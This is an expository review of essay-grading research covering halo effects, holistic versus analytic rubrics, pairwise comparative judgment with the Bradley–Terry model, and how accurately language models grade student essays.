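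The researchers used some judgment in settling on two qualities. Development and organization correlated at .82, slightly less than the two qualities the researchers kept separate, so there is a case for treating the development of ideas as its own quality. They also tried versions with three qualities, but some of those qualities correlated above .97. The evidence against four clearly separate qualities is stronger than the evidence for exactly two.

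Another analysis by Lai and colleagues seems to overstate illusory halo. They split each score into a part specific to its criterion, a part common to all scores given by the same method, and error. Among graders who scored every criterion, the variance of the common part was four to six times that of any criterion's own part. But the single-criterion graders' scores also had a large common part, and the two groups' common parts correlated at .91. The researchers found this puzzling, since graders who see only one criterion have no other scores to influence them. Much of the common part is plausibly the general merit of the essays, which both groups were reading. It could also be a bias that all graders share, which Eckes and Jin call the "common rater halo effect".

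The experiment also has limited implications for argument because none of its four criteria covered the quality of reasoning or the handling of objections. Seventh-graders may differ mostly in general command of writing, which would make all their scores rise and fall together. Among adults who all write correct, orderly prose, reasoning scores might differ more clearly from the others, though this is a guess. With philosophical arguments, there is the further question of whether reasoning itself divides into parts.

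### Second-language writers

Lai and colleagues note that most earlier researchers had also found criterion scores too highly correlated to support the distinctions the criteria were meant to draw. They cite one exception, Carr's *A Comparison of the Effects of Analytic and Holistic Rating Scale Types* (2000), which concluded that holistic and analytic scores were different in kind for students of English as a second language. Carr used 83 essays from a placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles. Graders first scored them for content, organization and language, with language counted double, and other graders later rescored them on a new holistic scale. The two sets of scores correlated at only .50.

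However, the two scales did not measure the same thing. UCLA had based the new holistic scale entirely on language, including grammar, vocabulary and the links between sentences, and had dropped content. The low correlation may therefore have more to do with what the graders judged than with whether they gave one score or three. Carr's sample was also under 100, which he describes as the usual minimum for factor analysis.

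His analysis of the separate scores agrees fairly well with the Pearson results. He could distinguish language from the other qualities, but he recommended treating content and organization as one until further research settled the matter. UCLA's graders had found those two hard to tell apart in practice, which was one reason for abandoning the three-part scale.

The stronger evidence for separate qualities in second-language writing comes from a 1990 study by Barbara Kroll that Carr describes. In 100 essays by advanced students, ratings of organization and coherence correlated at only about .08 with measures of grammatical accuracy. This supports Park's point about the uneven profiles of second-language writers, but it does not show whether scores can separate content from organization, or one part of an argument from another.

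### Ways to reduce illusory halo

The most direct remedy is to give each criterion to a different grader, as Lai and colleagues did, but with four criteria and two graders for each, every essay needs eight readings instead of two. With a language model as the grader, the nearest equivalent is to ask about each criterion in a separate request. An option that needs fewer human graders is to have one person score all the essays on one criterion before starting on the next. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, a paper on scoring written applications to an occupational therapy course, cites earlier research in which this reduced halo. The grader may still remember an essay from the previous round.

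Randomizing the order of the criteria seems to reduce halo a little. In one experiment, 11 newly trained Korean graders scored 30 argumentative essays about smoking in restaurants three times, on content, organization, vocabulary and language use. They saw the criteria one at a time, in that order, in reverse order or in random order, and could not go back to change a score. Halo was similar in the two fixed orders and somewhat weaker in the random one. Both fixed orders placed content next to organization and vocabulary next to language use, so a judgment about one criterion may have influenced the score for the related one. The evidence is modest because the researcher measured halo by how clearly the criteria differed in difficulty, and those differences were at most half a point on a seven-point scale under any order.

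Testing programs that want both kinds of score often ask for the holistic score first, so that working through the criteria does not affect it. Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order*, tested this on 257 middle-school papers with a six-point scale. Holistic scores averaged 2.79 when graders gave only that score, 2.77 when they gave it before the criterion scores, and 3.00 when they gave it afterwards. Singer and LeMahieu concluded that the holistic score should come first. They suggest that graders who start with the criteria look for accomplishment on each one and give writers the benefit of the doubt. Scores for conventions hardly changed, perhaps because counting errors leaves less room for generosity.

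Their other figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the graders who scored the criteria first may just have been more lenient. There were only six of them, and they gave an average of 3.22 for ideas, while the graders who scored only the criteria gave 2.88. Neither group had given a holistic score at that point, so the order of scoring can't explain the gap. Order also makes almost no difference when each group's holistic score is compared with the average of its own criterion scores. The holistic score was 0.11 lower when it came second and 0.09 lower when it came first.

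Scoring the whole first may also keep the holistic score independent but let it influence the criterion scores. One grader who worked in that order said she expected her scores to be fairly consistent and had to remind herself that they did not need to match. The study compared average scores, not correlations between criteria, so it cannot show whether this happened often.

### Identifying graders with a statistical model

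A testing program can also look for halo in scores it already has. In a Rasch facets model, a standard tool for analyzing graded tests, the chance of getting a score of 4 instead of 3 on a criterion depends on the writer's ability, the difficulty of that step on that criterion, and the grader's severity. Written as an equation, where P is the probability of each score,

ln(P₄ / P₃) = ability − difficulty of the step − severity.

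*A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects* (Jin and Chiu, 2022) divides graders into two classes, normal and halo. Each criterion has its own difficulty for normal graders, but all the criteria have the same difficulty for halo graders, as if there were only one. The model estimates the probability that each grader belongs to the halo class. If most graders score description lower than structure, a grader who scores the two alike will stand out. Eckes and Jin report that the method classified more than 99% of graders correctly in simulated data.

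Eckes and Jin applied a model with a separate class for halo graders to a test of German for foreign university applicants, in which the writing task includes an argument. They found no convincing case of halo in a data set with 18 graders and three criteria, and three probable halo graders in another with 12 graders and nine criteria. But the model did not fit either data set better than the ordinary model, and using it changed writers' rankings by only about one place on average. They warn that halo graders were harder to detect because each grader had scored few essays, about 30 in the second data set, and because most of the criteria were similar in difficulty.

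The model also detects only one form of halo. A grader might add a point to every score for essays that made a good first impression, but still score description lower than structure on average. The criteria would differ in difficulty for that grader, so the model could classify the grader as normal. The model would also miss a bias that every grader shared.

Newer research uses the time graders take, which onscreen marking systems record. *Human ratings take time* (Jin and Eckes, 2023) develops a model that analyzes ratings and rating times together, and *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo* (2026) includes rating times in the analysis of halo graders. Rating time could plausibly help identify these graders, because repeating an impression takes less effort than making a new judgment for each criterion. But a fast grader may just be experienced, so a short rating time would be a reason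 to check someone's scores, not proof of halo.

### The case against measuring halo

Some psychologists who studied ratings of job performance came to doubt that halo was worth measuring. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, pointed out that researchers had no agreed definition of it. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, argued that every main element of the standard view was wrong or doubtful: that halo is common, is a rater error, inflates correlations and does harm. They called for a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research, because true and illusory halo were hard to separate and halo's consequences were often unclear.

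Halo raises the correlations between scores, but random error lowers them. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* deals with studies in which ratings correlated less than the underlying qualities did, as if raters had exaggerated the differences. Its reanalysis supported the explanation that inaccurate ratings can hide positive halo in such data. The Pearson figures show the same pattern. For all six pairs of criteria, the correlation from graders who scored everything was lower than the estimated correlation without random error, even though these graders clearly carried something over from one criterion to another.

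Some researchers proposed statistically removing the influence of the overall rating from the specific ones, but *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* argues that this also removes real differences in performance. An essay's overall merit depends on its reasoning, so a reasoning score with overall merit taken out no longer measures reasoning.

Halo may not be a stable habit of particular graders either. The laboratory study *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater* (Murphy and Anhalt, 1992) found that a rater's halo error was moderately stable across occasions when the people and the behavior being rated stayed the same, but barely stable when both changed (an average stability of .18). This is a problem for any model that sorts graders into permanent classes. Two of the Korean graders showed halo under all three orders, but they scored the same 30 essays each time and might not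 have shown it with different essays.

Later research addresses part of this criticism. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt thought it impossible to separate true from illusory halo in most field settings. Eckes and Jin reply that this is no longer generally true, because Jin and Chiu's model needs only ordinary scoring data. That seems too optimistic, because the model assumes a lot about the form halo takes. The Pearson design, which compares separate and shared graders, is a better answer because it needs fewer assumptions, but few testing programs could afford to use it routinely.

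It is harder to show that halo makes scores less accurate. In the Pearson data, two graders agreed less closely on each criterion when they scored all four (correlations of .39 to .49) than when they scored only one (.47 to .55), so scoring all four may have made the scores less reliable. However, the proportion of identical scores was nearly the same, and either divided attention or halo could lower agreement. Measuring accuracy also requires knowing what scores the essays deserved. Researchers usually rely on experts for that, and Eckes and Jin note that experts may be subject to illusory halo themselves.

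## What does each kind of score leave out?

A holistic score leaves out the grader's reasons, and criterion scores leave out any quality that is not on the list. Both gaps would remain even if graders agreed perfectly and showed no halo effect. Critics of criterion scoring have fairly good evidence that short lists miss qualities experienced readers care about, but much weaker evidence that those readers' overall judgments are more accurate.

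### What one number hides

Broad (2003), in *What We Really Value*, studied a first-year writing program at a large American university where teachers decided in groups, without a rubric, which students passed. To prepare, about 50 of them voted on the same sample essays and then argued about the results. One essay, "Gramma Sally", was a lively and rather shocking portrait with weak grammar and focus. Another, "Pops", had clean, controlled sentences, but several teachers found it pat and clichéd. "Pops" passed by 45 votes to 6, while "Gramma Sally" failed by 26 to 24.

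Neither verdict would help its writer much. The student who wrote "Gramma Sally" might conclude that she should write essays more like "Pops", although some teachers who failed her essay may have liked it for qualities that "Pops" lacked. A second group of teachers could easily have passed both essays, giving the two writers the same result for opposite reasons.

A single verdict can also hide a disagreement about what the test is for. Some City University teachers thought an unrevised in-class essay was the best evidence of a student's ability. Others thought the program existed to teach revision, and its director did not want a student to fail because of the in-class essay. Two graders could so reach opposite verdicts on the same folder of work, and "pass" or "fail" would not show why.

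Defenders of holistic scoring usually reply that weighing an essay's qualities against one another is part of a grader's expertise, and that a formula would do it worse. Sadler (2009) makes this case in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, arguing that the importance of one quality can depend on another. In the compulsory-voting essay, for instance, the faulty reply to the objection matters a great deal because so much of the essay rests on it, but the same mistake in a side remark would matter little. Sadler calls these dependencies interactions and points out that six criteria have 15 possible pairs. A holistic grader can take interactions into account without listing them. The grader can also write down reasons afterwards, though these may not show what produced the score.

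Sadler reviews research on expert judgment in other fields, where formulas did as well as experts or better in some cases, and experts consistently beat the formulas in others. Some researchers replaced a formula's carefully estimated weights with equal or even random ones and lost little accuracy. He argues that these results do not transfer to grading, partly because graders have no independent outcome to check their judgments against, as a doctor might check a diagnosis against a scan. That seems right, but without such a check, nobody can show that the expert's weighing is better than a fixed rule either. Sadler also concedes that traditional holistic graders have well-documented faults. For example, they mark a middling essay down after a run of good ones, and their standards drift as they work through a large pile.

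### Do criterion scores tell writers what to fix?

Park notes that teachers and course designers can use separate scores to fit lessons to students' needs. The benefit disappears if the student sees only the total. The voting essay scored 16 out of 24, and 125 combinations of four scores from 1 to 6 add up to 16, while only one adds up to 24. A reader therefore learns almost as little about an essay's strengths and weaknesses from a middling total as from a middling holistic score.

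This arithmetic also helps explain a pattern that Sadler describes, in which graders agree on an essay's overall grade but differ substantially on the separate criteria. That may be tolerable for a selection test, but it means that the advice a student gets depends on who read the essay. The halo effect makes this worse, since a low score for organization may only reflect the grader's poor overall impression of the essay.

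Criterion scores are probably most useful when the criterion refers to something the writer can find on the page. A student who gets a 2 for the reply to an objection can reread the reply and ask what is wrong with it, but a 2 for organization gives the student much less information about what to fix.

### Sadler's case against preset criteria

Sadler's main argument is that a list of criteria fixed in advance cannot represent everything that a competent reader takes into account. He claims that many essays would therefore get different grades from holistic and analytic scoring even if graders made no mistakes.

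Analytic scores leave things out partly because any list of criteria is a sample. Published essay rubrics commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler mentions a collection of more than 50, drawn from published lists, that was still incomplete. Sooner or later a teacher will meet an essay whose most important quality is missing from the rubric. She must then either count that quality, which breaks an implicit promise to students that only the published criteria will decide the grade, or ignore it and give a grade she believes is wrong. Sadler adds that people can recognize some qualities only through experience and may never put them into words, in which case a longer list would not help.

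Criteria also overlap. A teacher who has scored an essay for either coherence or structure may find little left to assess under the other, even though the two may seem distinct to the committee that writes the rubric.

Finally, an analytic total can differ from a teacher's judgment of the whole essay. An essay that strikes the teacher as brilliant may miss the top total because it is not outstanding on every criterion, and one that does well on every criterion may strike the same teacher as mediocre. According to Sadler, teachers commonly deal with this by adjusting the criterion scores until the total matches the grade they think the essay deserves. He also quotes a 1963 observation that beginners set the total by general impression and then divide the points among the criteria. Both practices produce holistic scores presented as analytic ones, so a testing program would learn little from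 them about the separate qualities.

Sadler gathered these observations in conversations with university teachers in many fields. Some recognized the problems immediately, while others did so only after he described them or when they next graded. He gives no counts, so the article shows that the problems occur but not how often.

A mismatch between the two grades also does not show which one is wrong. Teachers tend to trust their overall judgment, and Sadler considers it more accurate because it can take in more of the essay. But it can also take in more that is irrelevant. If a grader feels that 16 is too low for the voting essay because its opening is so confident, the total may be right, and the feeling may be the bias that separate scores were supposed to correct.

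Park cites Edward White (1994) and George Hillocks (1995), two American specialists in the teaching of writing, for the view that good writing is more than a collection of skills. They object that a tally of sub-skills gives the false impression that a reader can assess writing fairly by examining each feature in isolation. This objection applies most strongly to the total score. A teacher could accept it and still report separate scores, as long as nobody treated their sum as a measure of the essay's quality. White himself accepts written criteria. His textbook includes a scoring guide for holistic graders, whose top level names five things to look for, including depth of thought and coherent organization.

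### Where the 124 criteria come from

In the early 1990s, Broad recorded the meetings of a group of college writing teachers and interviewed some of them. He decided only later to study their criteria, and regretted that his interviews had not covered them. He then searched about 700 pages of transcripts and documents for anything that a teacher said had influenced a decision to pass or fail a student. His first list had 124 entries. Critics of rubrics sometimes wrongly claim that the teachers named 124 criteria, instead of the usual five or six, when someone asked for them.

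Broad merged entries that meant much the same and arrived at 89:

| Kind of factor | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities of the text | 31 | significance, liveliness, unity |
| Features of the text | 15 | mechanics, length, title |
| Context | 22 | the student's progress, suspected plagiarism, attendance |
| Other influences | 21 | comparison with other essays, a grader's indecision |

Only the first two rows, 46 criteria in all, describe the essays themselves. Those criteria come from the remarks of dozens of people over a whole term, so they do not show that any one teacher used all 46 on one essay. Broad also arranged the 31 qualities into seven groups, with three criteria left over. Grouped this way, his map is not much longer than an ordinary rubric.

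The study still supports Sadler's point about sampling. The teachers talked most about what Broad calls "significance", the sense that the writer had discovered something while writing, and second most about liveliness. Many rubrics mention neither. Broad complains that Diederich and his colleagues sorted their readers' comments into 55 categories and then reduced them to five leanings.

He concludes that if a rubric succeeds in narrowing what graders attend to, they grade students by different standards from those the students' teachers applied in class. If it fails, it misrepresents how they grade. This argument assumes that the standards teachers apply when nobody restricts them are the right ones, but some of the standards in Broad's transcripts are hard to defend.

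### What stated criteria protect

The director of the City University program thought "Pops" sophisticated and skillful. She said she particularly liked a stripped-down style because she had grown up on writers who learned from Hemingway and E. B. White. Other teachers had marked as clichés some of the passages she admired as understated. Teachers also judged the students themselves, for example as arrogant or humble. One student had revised every paper in his folder, but his teacher gave him little credit because he had done it all in the last two days.

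A stated list of criteria gives a writer some protection against such judgments. A student who knows that her grade depends on the reasons she gives for a claim can object if a teacher marks her down for ornate sentences. Sadler himself sets out the case for published criteria: students know what to aim at, graders apply the same standard to everyone, and students can see how their grades were decided. Broad credits rubrics with making essay tests respectable and affordable when the alternative was a multiple-choice grammar test, and with holding graders to account.

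Teachers can also add a decisive quality to the rubric for the next class if they find that it was omitted. Sadler answers that adding criteria does not solve the problem, because the more finely someone divides a judgment, the harder it becomes to put the pieces back together. He is probably right that no revision will produce a complete list, but an incomplete list can still be fairer than a verdict nobody can question. Sadler does not claim that his criticisms establish the case for holistic grading. He recommends that students learn to judge whole pieces of work themselves, and to give reasons, so that they come to understand what their teachers mean by quality.

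### A tidy essay with a missing step

Sadler proposes that a list of criteria is adequate if nobody can find or construct an outstanding piece of work that does not excel on every criterion, or a poor piece that is strong on all of them.

The test is easy to fail with argumentative essays. Suppose an essay argues that compulsory voting would lead to better laws. Its first paragraph shows, with good figures, that turnout is higher where voting is compulsory. The second shows that nonvoters are mostly younger and poorer than voters. The third gives convincing examples of politicians looking after the groups that vote. The essay then concludes that compulsory voting would lead to better laws.

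The thesis is clear, every paragraph has solid support, and the order is sensible. An analytic grader who scored clarity, support, organization and wording could justifiably give a 6 for each. But the evidence shows at most that laws would reflect the wishes of more people. The writer never argues that such laws would be better, so the conclusion does not follow. This fault lies in the relation between the paragraphs and the thesis, so a grader who checked each paragraph separately could miss it.

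Adding a fifth criterion, whether the conclusion follows from the reasons, would improve an analytic rubric, and the ability to make such revisions is an advantage of analytic scoring. The total could still be misleading, because an essay with four 6s and a 1 on the new criterion would get 25 out of 30, a strong score for an argument that fails. To score that criterion, the grader also has to consider the argument as a whole, so it is a kind of overall judgment, limited to the reasoning.

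Holistic graders can also miss a gap in the argument. An expert who reads for the whole may see it at once, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to look for it, and smooth prose can hide it. In the City University transcripts, teachers spent 1,571 lines discussing mechanics such as grammar and spelling and only 23 discussing consistency and contradiction, which gives some reason for concern. Broad warns that the number of lines does not measure importance, and many of the assignments were personal narratives or portraits, in which logical gaps matter less. Still, a program that wants its graders to check whether the conclusion follows should probably include that in their instructions.

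Analytic scoring can also fail the other half of Sadler's test by underrating an excellent essay. A one-page essay might refute a popular view with a single well-chosen counterexample, yet have no introduction, no survey of objections and hardly any organization. Many readers would think it excellent, but it would score average at best on the four original criteria.

### Two claims that the debate runs together

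The critics' evidence counts against the claim that a short fixed list captures the parts of an essay's quality, but it does little to show that quality has no parts. Defenders of analytic scoring often argue as if the two claims, that quality has parts and that a short fixed list captures them, must be true or false together. Sadler says that only multiple criteria can explain the quality of complex work. Broad would replace the rubric with a longer and more detailed account of the criteria, and Broad's *Instructions for Classroom Dynamic Criteria Mapping* (2005) invites teachers and students to draw one up together from what the teacher actually values.

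Qualities that nobody can put into words are the hardest to account for. Broad's list includes a "mystery criterion", which came up in 10 of his 27 transcripts and seems to cover something that teachers responded to but could not identify. A reader may respond to a real feature of an essay without having a name for it, so this criterion does not show that quality lacks parts. But graders who can record only scores on named criteria cannot report what they noticed. A rubric with room for an unlisted strength or fault would let them report it, and teachers could use those reports when they revise the list.

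## Can overall judgments be made reliable by comparing essays in pairs?

Comparing essays in pairs can rank them very reliably by overall quality, but mainly because the method pools many judgments of each essay. Averaging a similar number of ordinary holistic scores seems to work about as well. In *comparative judgment*, a grader reads two essays and says only which is better overall. Other graders do the same with other pairs, and a statistical model turns the decisions into a score for each essay. Nobody has to list the qualities of good writing or decide what separates a 4 from a 5.

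Alastair Pollitt, a British assessment researcher, proposed the method in 2004 as an alternative to marking. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) summarize his argument that adding up many "micro-judgements" tends to favor reliability at the expense of validity, so an overall judgment is sometimes better. In *Comparative judgement for assessment*, Pollitt (2012) points out that marking is little more than two centuries old and presents comparison as a return to the holistic evaluation that he assumes came before marking.

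### From choices to a scale

The psychologist Louis Thurstone supplied the theory behind paired comparison in 1927. He assumed that the impression an object makes varies from one occasion to the next, so people sometimes prefer the weaker of two similar objects. How often they do so indicates how far apart the objects are, from no gap when opinion splits evenly to a large gap when nearly everyone prefers the same one.

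Most researchers now use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each essay a strength, γ, and predicts that

P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B).

Suppose the tidy essay with the missing step has a strength of 12, the short compulsory-voting essay a strength of 4, and a third essay, which only repeats its thesis, a strength of 1. Graders should then prefer the tidy essay to the short one 12/16, or 75%, of the time, and the short one to the third 4/5, or 80%, of the time. If quality is the logarithm of strength, the formula becomes

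ln(P / (1 − P)) = quality of A − quality of B.

A 75% preference therefore means a difference in quality of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, and an 80% preference means a difference of about 1.4. Adding these differences puts the tidy essay about 2.5 above the third essay, so it should beat it 92% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

Researchers start with the judges' choices and use software to find the scores that make those choices most probable. The software does not need a comparison of every pair, which would take 435 comparisons for 30 essays and 158,766 for 564. Developers of language models commonly use the same formula to train reward models on people's choices between two answers, so that the models can predict which answer people would prefer.

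Comparing essays in pairs removes differences in severity between graders, since a strict grader is equally strict with both essays, but it does not remove random error or disagreement about particular essays. Together, these two accounted for more of the variation in Han and Huang's holistic scores than severity did. Each comparison also gives less information than a score, because a narrow win counts the same as a clear one.

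### How many comparisons each essay needs

The usual measure of reliability is again the share of the variance in essays' scores that is not error, which the software estimates from the comparisons. Researchers can also split the graders at random into two halves, calculate essay scores separately from each half's comparisons, and correlate the two sets of scores. The correlation is easier to interpret but understates reliability because each set of scores uses only half the data.

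Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025, *Comparative judgement as a research tool*) recalculated both measures for 101 sets of comparisons, about three-quarters of them from education. Median reliability was .91 by the usual statistic and .79 by split halves. They conclude that the usual statistic generally reaches .8 if each essay appears in at least 20 comparisons, which means 300 comparisons for 30 essays. They set out to check an earlier meta-analysis of 49 assessments by Verhavert and colleagues, which had estimated that a reliability of .70 takes 10 to 14 appearances and .90 takes 26 to 37.

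Graders read an essay about 20 times if it appears in 20 comparisons. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the graders in Han and Huang's experiment could have ranked essays with a reliability of about .8 from four holistic scores per essay. This comparison is rough because the graders and essays differ, and choosing between two essays may be quicker than scoring them, but it does not suggest that comparing pairs saves work.

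Schools can reduce the amount of reading by comparing only a sample of texts. *A Two-Stage Method for Obtaining Reliable Teacher Assessments of Writing*, a 2020 study from the University of Western Australia, first uses pairwise comparisons to place sample texts on a scale. Teachers then match each pupil's text to the closest samples, much as Hillegas intended with his 1912 composition scale. The study reports high agreement among teachers who assessed primary pupils' narratives this way, though narratives may be easier to match than arguments.

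The number of graders matters too. In one data set Kinnear and colleagues analyzed, nine novices made all the comparisons. The usual statistic was .76, above the customary minimum of .7, but the split-half correlation was only .26. The usual statistic treats every decision as independent evidence, although all of one grader's decisions reflect the same tastes. Kinnear and colleagues recommend raising the minimum to .8, and they cite earlier advice to use at least ten graders.

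### When software chooses the pairs

The highest reliability figures come from adaptive designs, in which software uses the results so far to choose the next pair, usually two essays that seem close in quality. Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays this way and reported a reliability of .97.

That figure is probably too high. If 100 essays are equally good, a first round of 50 comparisons will still produce 50 winners and 50 losers by chance. If the software then pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers, the first round remains the only direct evidence about how the two groups compare, and the winners won every time. The model will place the groups far apart, so the scores will vary widely although the essays do not. With random pairing, first-round losers would meet winners again and beat them about half the time, and the gap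 would shrink. Real adaptive systems mix the essays more than this, but they can exaggerate differences for the same reason.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, used English exam essays to measure how much adaptive pairing inflates reliability. Reported reliability was .97 with adaptive pairing, .82 when graders compared every possible pair within a subset of the essays, and .70 with a non-adaptive design. (The later journal article gives .84 and .72 for the last two.) Yet the scores from the non-adaptive design correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, so the higher reliability did not mean greater validity. Kinnear and colleagues found a similar pattern across studies, with reliability averaging .92 in 19 adaptive data sets and .85 in 32 non-adaptive ones with similar numbers of comparisons.

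### Three methods in one experiment

In *How Reliable is Performance-Based Assessment?*, a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, Sievers (2023) compared analytic, holistic and comparative methods. The graders, 135 first-year psychology students, all assessed the same 30 essays of 100 to 250 words, in which second-year students had drawn conclusions about the validity of the tests used for admission to their program. One group scored each essay on eight rubric points, a second gave each essay an overall score using a short list of criteria, and graders in a third used the same list to compare 30 pairs of essays each.

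Sievers had expected analytic scoring to be the most reliable. She reported a reliability of .39 for analytic scoring, .45 for holistic scoring and .95 for comparison, but these figures measure different things. The first two are for a single grader, while the third is for the combined decisions of all 43 graders in the comparison group. The Spearman–Brown formula gives rough estimates of the missing figures:

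| Method | Graders | Average time | Reliability of one grader | Reliability of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic | 44 | 51 minutes | .39 | .97 (estimated) |
| Holistic | 48 | 32 minutes | .45 | .98 (estimated) |
| Comparative | 43 | 41 minutes | .3 (estimated) | .95 |

When the whole group's judgments were pooled, all three methods ranked the essays with almost perfect consistency. For individual graders, comparison may have been the least reliable method, although it took longer than holistic scoring. Sievers warns that the coefficients are not equivalent. The graders were beginners who did not know the subject, so experienced teachers might have done better with one method or another.

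The other studies that Sievers reviews had conflicting results. Two in secondary education found comparison more reliable than holistic scoring, while a 2021 study by a different Han found it less reliable than analytic scoring, perhaps because scoring with the rubric produced more judgments of each performance. Thurstone's theory does not settle the question either. Sievers notes that Thurstone worked with things people could judge quickly, such as short statements, and thought his law harder to apply to more varied material. Essays are varied in this sense, since two on the same question can be good in quite different ways.

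### What a ranking conceals

A student whose essay gets 0.8 on a comparative scale learns that the essay was better than average for the set but, as with any single score, not why, unless graders take extra time to write comments. The scale is also relative. The software usually sets the average near zero, so a strong class and a weak class get the same average score. To award grades, a testing program has to include some essays whose grades are already known or have someone set the grade boundaries.

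The model predicts how likely each decision was and flags graders who often choose the less likely essay, which Whitehouse and Pollitt present as a form of quality control. In the Groningen experiment, eight of the 43 graders exceeded the software's recommended limit, but Sievers kept them because removing them barely changed the results.

This check can catch carelessness, but it measures how far a grader departs from the consensus, which may be wrong. If nine graders in ten miss the gap in the tidy essay's argument, the one who notices it and votes against the essay will look inconsistent. A program that removes such graders would raise its reliability by discarding its best judgments.

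The model also assumes that all graders look for roughly the same thing. In three of the data sets that Kinnear and colleagues analyzed, ordinary consumers compared coffee, ice cream or pizza. Reliability stayed below .8 even though each sample appeared in more than 100 comparisons, probably because people like different foods. Diederich's readers, with their five leanings, may have disagreed about essays in a similar way. According to *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*, a 2021 study by Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, the usual statistic can overestimate reliability when graders apply different standards.

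### Comparing arguments on one quality at a time

Graders can also compare essays on one criterion at a time, which produces a separate scale for each criterion without asking anyone to choose a number. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested whether language models could do this. They used 1,271 short arguments on 20 debate topics and 13,952 pairs that crowdworkers had already judged. For each pair, a crowdworker had chosen the better argument, or a tie, on three qualities:

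- logical quality, or whether acceptable and relevant premises give enough support to the conclusion;
- rhetorical quality, or whether the argument would persuade its audience;
- dialectical quality, or whether it helps to resolve the disagreement, for instance by answering objections.

Twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, judged the same pairs three times on each quality. The researchers took the majority answer and used the Bradley–Terry formula to produce rankings. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, matched the crowdworkers on 53% of pairs, compared with 36% for random answers. Its rankings correlated with the crowdworkers' rankings at .48 for logical, .49 for rhetorical and .46 for dialectical quality. Ocampo and colleagues also report a kappa of .49, but random answers scored .29 on their measure, whereas ordinary kappa would be near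 0, so the figure can't be compared with the kappas of human graders.

Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so part of the mismatch may come from errors in the human rankings. The models were also not the latest versions.

Ocampo and colleagues conclude from the near-identical results for the three qualities that they were about equally difficult to judge. Another plausible explanation is that the model and the crowdworkers relied on much the same general impression each time, as graders with a halo effect do. The models were not told to ignore the other two qualities, and Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have let one affect another. Researchers could check whether the model's logical ranking resembles the crowdworkers' logical ranking more than their rhetorical one. If it doesn't, the three comparisons add little to a single overall one. The study did not include a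 comparison of overall quality, so it cannot show whether comparing by criterion works better.

The models' consistency was also a poor guide to their accuracy. The small model Olmo2-7B gave the same answer in all three runs for every pair, but its rankings had a correlation of about zero with the crowdworkers'. It chose the second argument in 67% to 94% of pairs, depending on the quality and the instructions, while the crowdworkers chose it in about 41%. Unlike repeating the question in the same order, presenting each pair in both orders would reveal this bias.

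## Do language-model graders do better with one question or many?

On the evidence so far, asking a language model about each criterion does not make it a better grader than asking for one overall score. In the most relevant test, on argumentative school essays, a single overall score came clearly closer to the human score with three of five models and about as close with the other two. For most kinds of text, it makes little difference whether the model scores all the criteria in one request or in separate requests. The exception is essays by learners of English, which two of three models scored more accurately when they scored all the criteria together. Researchers usually recommend separate requests to avoid halo effects, but separate requests can remove only some of them.

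### Three ways to ask

A teacher who wants a language model to grade the short compulsory-voting essay can ask for one overall score, with or without a rubric. She can also ask for four scores in a single request, for clarity, support, the reply to the objection and wording. Or she can send four requests, each with the essay and one of these criteria.

In analytic scoring, a language model can score all the criteria in one answer or each in a separate request. In one answer, earlier scores can affect later ones, because the model generates text piece by piece and each piece depends on everything before it. If it gives a 5 for clarity and then scores the reply to the objection, the 5 is part of the text from which it produces the second score. With separate requests, the text for each score doesn't include the others.

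Researchers use "holistic" for different set-ups. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, use it for giving the model the whole rubric in one request and getting back a verdict on every criterion. Other researchers use it for a single overall verdict. A claim that holistic grading works better for language models could therefore refer to either set-up.

### One overall score or several

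*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models on nearly 40,000 student essays from three collections. ASAP 2.0 contains persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, each with one overall score from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE and DREsS contain essays by learners of English, scored on six criteria in ELLIPSE and on content, organization and language in DREsS. The models had no training on essay scoring. One version of the prompt gave only the scale and the names of any criteria, and the other gave the full rubric.

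The best model was the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. With the full rubric, its overall scores on ASAP 2.0 agreed with the human scores at a quadratic weighted kappa of .60. Its criterion scores agreed less well, averaging .32 on ELLIPSE and .41 on DREsS with the better of the two prompts. It also consistently scored language lower than the human graders did, including by a full point on a five-point scale for grammar and conventions on ELLIPSE.

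This harshness accounts for much of the low agreement, because quadratic weighted kappa falls when one grader is stricter than the other. Kappa equals twice the covariance of the two sets of scores, divided by the sum of their variances and the squared difference between their means. Leaving out the squared difference gives a rough estimate of the agreement after correcting for the model's strictness. For grammar, this raises kappa from .20 to .49. The table uses results from the short prompt, so kappa for the overall score is .53 instead of .60.

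| Collection | What the model scored | Kappa | Model's average minus human average | Kappa with that difference removed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | Overall quality | .53 | −0.39 | .59 |
| ELLIPSE | Cohesion | .57 | −0.12 | .58 |
| ELLIPSE | Syntax | .41 | −0.48 | .54 |
| ELLIPSE | Vocabulary | .28 | −0.55 | .43 |
| ELLIPSE | Phraseology | .25 | −0.74 | .45 |
| ELLIPSE | Conventions | .22 | −1.05 | .52 |
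| ELLIPSE | Grammar | .20 | −1.04 | .49 |
| DREsS | Language | .46 | −0.50 | .56 |
| DREsS | Organization | .39 | −0.24 | .41 |
| DREsS | Content | .39 | +0.18 | .40 |

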